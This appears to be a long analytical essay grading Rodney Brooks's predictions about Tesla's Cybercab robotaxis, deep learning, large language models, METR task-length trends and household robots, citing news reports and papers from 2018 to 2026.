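NHTSA recorded eight Cybercab crashes in roughly the first two months of the service (Loynds 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved supervised cars with steering wheels, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. Several were trivial, such as hitting a pothole at 5 mph, and another vehicle rear-ended the Cybercab in at least one.

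Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes a crash in Austin at 5 mph that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* agrees that none of the driverless cars was going faster than about 5 mph, but attributes both reported injuries to high-speed runs with a test driver. Including the Model Ys, Tesla's robotaxis have had more than 40 reported incidents. Calculating a useful crash rate would require knowing how many miles the cars drove with and without supervisors over the same period.

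Loynds also writes that Tesla's remote operators caused some of the incidents, and that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. But the reports leave out takeovers that went well, so they can't show how often takeovers go wrong.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes take control of the cars, whereas Waymo's only give advice. When Tesla's staff take control, the car fails to meet even Brooks's looser 2019 definition of driverless. It is unclear how often this happens. Tesla has a driverless service with an unusual backup if it is rare, but Brooks's word "facade" would still partly apply if it is common.

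The Cybercab also faces questions about whether it complies with federal safety rules. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reported that Tesla considers the car exempt from federal rules on manual controls. The day after the launch, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency then sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the car met federal safety standards. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 more days, until October 30.

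### What happened to the owners' cars

Tesla's 2019 promise was about cars that people already owned, and Tesla has delivered none of it so far. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a similar kind of service, driverless taxis whose cars "are also used with drivers at other times", would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. He thought the timing would depend on the price of sensors, because owners would be paying for equipment they didn't use when they drove themselves. Tesla's reliance on cheap cameras was one way to address that problem.

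The date passed without any such service, so the prediction was correct by Brooks's rules, but he wasn't pleased with it. In January 2025 he wrote that many Tesla buyers had paid for the software because they hoped to send their cars out as taxis, and that Musk had then announced in 2024 that the service would use specially built vehicles. "I got suckered by his hype," Brooks admitted. He now thought such services were unlikely before 2050.

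The admission was candid, but he may have overcorrected. Tesla did not wait for its special vehicle, and most of its cities still have only Model Ys, which are ordinary cars with steering wheels. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027. The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with HW3, an older Tesla onboard computer, so some people who bought their cars on the original promise may have to wait longer or miss out.

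Musk's previous dates are a good reason to doubt this one. But Tesla went from safety monitors in every paid robotaxi to driverless service in eight cities within a year, and under Brooks's revised forecast it has more than two decades to extend that to private cars. The earlier figure of one million is now one of the targets in Musk's $1 trillion pay package, which requires a million robotaxis in operation, several hundred times as many as Tesla has today.

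## Was Brooks right about the limits of deep learning?

Several of Brooks's AI predictions are about what people would say, which makes them harder to check than predictions about robotaxis. His 2018 table of AI and robotics predictions has 14 lines. The first six concern deep learning and how people judge progress in AI, and Brooks had settled four of them by January 2022.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's view in January 2022 |
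|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Correct |
| The technical press reports those limits | BY 2018 | Correct |
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Correct |
| Venture capitalists realize that a company needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic, as many already had |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning emerges | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Open, with no completely new candidate |
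| The press and researchers move past the Turing Test and Asimov's three laws | NET 2022 | "On the cusp" |

The Turing Test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and Asimov's laws are rules for robots from science fiction.

The first correct mark required no foresight, because Brooks published the table on January 1, 2018, a day after the BY 2017 deadline, and noted in it that the grumbling had already begun. His evidence for the third correct mark was thin. He had predicted stories that the era of deep learning was over, but the Economist article he cited in January 2021 was headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", which is a much weaker claim. He concluded, "So we are there," but admitted in the same note that hype was still the main topic of AI stories in the popular press.

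There are so many newspapers and magazines that at least one will have printed almost any opinion by a given date. Brooks could have named a few outlets in advance and counted their stories each year, but that would only have measured the mood of journalists, and deep learning kept improving even as they criticized it.

The investor prediction is the only one of the six that Brooks marked against himself, and he may have conceded too soon. In 2021 he wrote that many investors had seen through the hype, and he blamed his own frustration for his original date. By January 2025 he was complaining that venture money always goes to whatever promises impossibly large payoffs, which, if true, means investors hadn't learned much.

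Brooks's Turing Test prediction came true. A year after the 2022 scorecard, he noticed that the test was missing from press coverage of ChatGPT, whose performance "pushes way past the old comparisons". But he had wanted people to outgrow a bad test, and they seem to have dropped it largely because machines got so good at it.

### Three candidates for the "next big thing"

In January 2022 Brooks was unimpressed by three ideas that he saw getting people excited: transformers, foundation models and unsupervised learning. He conceded that there was "something going on" with large language models (LLMs), which use transformers, but thought it was much less important than people imagined. The excitement reminded him of 1966, when people over-interpreted Eliza, a chatbot that took up only a few kilobytes. He thought foundation models, which are large trained models that developers adapt to particular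 uses, had led to self-important announcements and little intellectual progress. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, was an old idea.

Brooks treated these as separate candidates and dismissed each one, but LLMs, the eventual winner, fit all three descriptions. GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, was a transformer, developers could adapt it to many uses, and it had learned from unlabelled text.

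He also misunderstood how it worked. He called transformers "a front end to deep learning" that let it handle sequential data "rather than all input at once". A GPT-style transformer actually works like this:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers that also reflects its position.
2. In an attention layer, the network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1 and mixes in information from the tokens accordingly. In "The glass fell and it broke", for example, the numbers for "it" might draw heavily on "glass".
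3. A more ordinary neural network layer processes the result for each token. The network then repeats steps 2 and 3 through many layers.
4. The final numbers give a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

During training, the software adjusts the network's weights to make the real next token more probable. The whole transformer is therefore a deep network, with no separate deep learning system behind it. Brooks also had the point about sequence backwards. Earlier language networks usually read one word after another, while a transformer can process all of its input in parallel, though it has to produce its output one token at a time. Parallel processing makes it much more practical to train on huge amounts of text.

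Brooks's explanation in January 2025 was much better. He described how the model feeds each output token back in as input, and he admitted that nobody really understood why the results were so good. He still left out attention, the mechanism that gave the 2017 transformer paper its title, *Attention Is All You Need*.

### A reader's defence of GPT-3

In January 2021 Brooks called GPT-3 a "mirage" and agreed with a comparison to a ouija board, because people saw in it what they wished. He had some good examples of hype. In one, The Guardian asked GPT-3 for eight pieces of about 500 words, edited them together into 1,100 words, and presented the result as an essay by GPT-3.

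He then claimed that "GPT-n was actually invented" in 1956. That year Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described an imaginary machine that could pass the Turing Test by looking up a stored response to every possible input. Brooks thought GPT-3 was just like this machine, except that nobody in 1956 knew how to train one.

A reader called this absurd, because training was the hard part. The reader asked Brooks to address how transformers improve as they get bigger, and how GPT-3 could do arithmetic and solve Winograd schemas without explicit training on either. Winograd schemas are sentences in which it takes some common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

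The reader was right about the lookup table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, and GPT-3 had only 175 billion weights, or roughly 10^11. It could not have stored a response to each input, so it had to generalize. In OpenAI's tests, after seeing some worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions, and under 10% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 had evidently learned something about how to add, but not a reliable method.

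Brooks replied that neither GPT-3 nor transformers would have "significant or sustained long term impact", and that they would never rank with reinforcement learning, backpropagation or deep learning. He didn't respond to the point about arithmetic. A second reader pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seemed to use a transformer too. Brooks told the reader to "hold me to it" if transformers lasted longer than he expected.

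They have, and this was probably his worst forecast about AI. He had also written that GPT-3's output would keep it out of any serious product. Within months, a descendant of GPT-3 was suggesting code to programmers in GitHub Copilot. By January 2022 he was complaining that language models committed "intellectual theft of code", a serious charge but an odd one given the comparison to a ouija board.

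### Labels and objects

Brooks had a deeper reason for his doubts, the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how a symbol inside a machine comes to refer to something in the world. Older AI programs manipulated symbols, and their designers left perception for later. A program could check whether two symbols were the same and describe one in terms of others, but nothing connected the symbols to the world outside the program. Brooks argued that a human dictionary is circular too, but that its readers have physical experience of what many of the words describe.

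Brooks thought deep learning had solved only the problem of labelling images, although many people took its success at recognizing objects as a fuller solution. In his words, "it gives good label, and it gives poor object." A reader offered an example from a paper on image classifiers. Every picture of a pizza in one dataset apparently showed it on a wooden table, and some models could identify "pizza" from pixels of the table alone. The reader had some doubts about the experiments, but they illustrate how a system can produce the right label without having picked out the object.

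Brooks drew on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* to explain what deep learning was missing. Smith uses "registration" for the relationship a mind maintains with an object as its perceptions and the context change. If you put a cup behind a cereal box, you can no longer see it, but you still take it to be the same cup and know roughly where to reach. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022) connects registration to Smith's distinction between reckoning, which computers do, and judgement, which so far only humans are capable of.

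Brooks admitted that this part of his post was obscure. It is a reasonable account of what LLMs might lack, but it is a weak basis for forecasts because he didn't name any task that a system without registration couldn't do. In 2021 he wrote that GPT-3 had only words and their relationships, "with no model of the world". Four years later he said that LLMs seemed to infer some representation that was partly independent of any particular human language, which is at least more than words.

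### Were LLMs the "next big thing" he predicted?

Brooks's most disputed AI grade is for his prediction that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he wrote that all the candidates seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If nothing else emerged, he wrote, he would be "terribly disappointed" and probably have to give himself "a bad grade".

In January 2023 Brooks put forward neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older symbolic methods. His evidence was that people from all over the field seemed interested, that it had a new journal, and that Wikipedia's page on symbolic AI now mentioned it. He didn't expect the approach to last. He thought LLMs might find a niche, and Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* quotes his forecast that their "novelty will wear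 off" when people tried to build real systems with them.

A year later Brooks said his prediction had come true, because the next big thing had "definitely" arrived in 2023 in the form of LLMs. Practically everyone agreed on this, he argued, and it fell within his window. The key paper had also appeared in 2017, which matched his 2018 comment that there would already be published papers. He admitted to some luck with the dates. These are real successes, and the comment about existing papers was specific enough that it could have been wrong.

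But LLMs are deep learning. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that they are built on the same sort of networks, with many more layers. By the standard he set in 2022, he should have given himself the bad grade. He also predicted in 2018 that there would be many claims to the title before 2023 and that "none of them will pan out". Transformers and foundation models were both on his own list of such claims, and both did pan out.

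Brooks could have given a better defence than the one he gave. He counts neural networks as having been the next big thing three times, and deep learning was a neural network with more layers. If a large enough change within the same tradition counts, LLMs might count too. But he wrote "beyond deep learning" in the prediction, and in 2022 he clearly took those words seriously.

I think Brooks was right about when the field would get a new main topic, but wrong about deep learning running out of big ideas. He has until the end of 2027 for something really different to appear, but he doesn't seem to expect it from new kinds of neural network. He more recently predicted that no clear winner will emerge among them by 2036.

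In January 2026 Brooks asked whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes", explaining that in 2018 he had no idea what the big thing would be. That is fair for 2018, but he leaves out that he looked at the technology in 2021 and 2022 and dismissed it.

### Driving by learning alone

Brooks similarly doubted that pure learning would capture all the ways human drivers perceive, reason and predict what others will do. In January 2022 he called systems based largely on learning a "big unproven bet" and named two start-ups that had raised a lot of money to try them, Wayve for cars and Waabi for trucks.

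The bet was unproven then, and funding couldn't prove it. Cars on the road are better evidence, and some of the most relevant are Tesla's. In 2024 Tesla said in release notes that a neural network trained on video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code in FSD's city driving. Tesla now has driverless taxis in eight cities, so a company can evidently run a service that relies heavily on learning. It is less clear that the service is safe enough. Comparing it with Waymo's doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the two companies also use different sensors.

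Brooks made his objection more specific in January 2025, citing a Wall Street Journal video about crashes in which a system failed to recognize an overturned double trailer because it had not seen enough examples. He thought the "fetish" for learning everything from end to end led engineers to ignore simple algorithms that would help, such as one based on looming. As a car approaches an object, the object takes up more of the view. Dividing the object's apparent width by the rate at which it is growing gives the time to collision, if the speed is constant. An object that looks 10% wider each second is about ten seconds away. The calculation doesn't require identifying the object, so it should work for an overturned trailer as well as for a parked car.

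This is a good argument for adding such a check. It isn't much of an argument against learning, since a company can use both.

### Language models since 2022

The strongest evidence against Brooks's view of LLMs is how quickly they have taken on longer work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that this length was about an hour for the best model and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are mostly software with checkable answers, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to other jobs, but this growth doesn't fit the idea that LLMs are a novelty wearing off.

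In January 2025, Brooks warned against "exponentialism", which is assuming that other technologies will improve as steadily as computer chips did. He thought making LLMs bigger was probably no longer making them much better. The warning is sensible, and METR's trend could stop. But it didn't stop when he suggested it might. METR measured a time horizon of more than two hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

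Brooks was more right about reliability. When he first used ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler for Apple's M1 chips, and it gave him detailed instructions that used plausibly named library calls that didn't exist. In January 2026 he argued that the important work was now in "boxing in" LLMs with other mechanisms. He also praised coding assistants as real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field, though "narrow" looks like an underestimate. Today's coding agents run programs and tests to check their work, which supports his long-held view that learning needs other machinery around it.

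Brooks may have marked himself too harshly on his prediction about conversational agents. In 2018 he predicted an agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into recognizable patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployment in 2025. He gave the 2025 date neither a NET nor a BY label, so it is unclear what would make that part of the prediction wrong. In January 2024 he decided that half of the prediction had come true, since people could talk aloud to ChatGPT, but it had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought LLMs would need a separate memory and probably continuous updates to the model itself.

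OpenAI had already added a separate memory to ChatGPT, which began saving facts about its users in 2024 and drawing on their past conversations in April 2025. The software retrieves this information and gives it to the model along with the new message. The model's weights don't change, but this is still long-term context in a deployed product in 2025, as Brooks predicted. He seems to have been grading a more ambitious goal, an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", rather than the prediction in his table.

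### Homes and hands

Brooks's robotics predictions have held up better. He expected it to be at least 2026 before a lab demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, and at least 2035 before an affordable one went on sale. He knows this market well because he co-founded iRobot, which introduced the Roomba in 2002 and had sold about 35 million by January 2022. Amazon's Astro impressed him that year because it could map a house within minutes without help, but it couldn't climb steps.

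Astro didn't become popular, and in July 2026 Brooks wrote that there had still been no demonstration. The "homes" that humanoid robot companies had shown were film sets with wide, clear walkways. He excludes small four-legged robots, which can scramble over obstacles, because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything else useful. Those are good reasons not to buy one, but the prediction was only about whether a robot could navigate, so excluding them makes it easier for him to be right.

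The same month, he declared two other predictions correct ahead of time: that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, and none would carry packages from a van into a house. The delivery prediction shows why he expects such robots to take so long. In 2021 a reader suggested that a Ford promotional video might count as a demonstration, and Brooks responded that a real system would have to park in a suitable place, get the robot out of the vehicle, decide where to leave the package, plan a path, cope with dogs and people on the way, and get up again after a fall. He thought only the path planning was nearly ready.

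Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would arrive between 2030 and 2040. In January 2026 he reported good progress with suction grippers but very little with fingered hands, and said machine learning had not sped up their development. He attributes this to companies training robots mostly on visual data, even though handling objects depends on forces. A suction cup avoids much of the problem because it bends to fit whatever it touches.

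Language models can still be useful to robots. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model scored how much each of a robot's practised skills would help with a request. A separate component, trained on robot experience, estimated which skills were likely to work then, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest combined score. This partly supports Brooks on grounding, because the link to the physical world came from outside the language model. It is little evidence about robot hands, since the model chose the steps and did not control the arm. Brooks also thinks that a robot needs to work 99.9% of the time before people can use it, and that getting there typically takes at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration.
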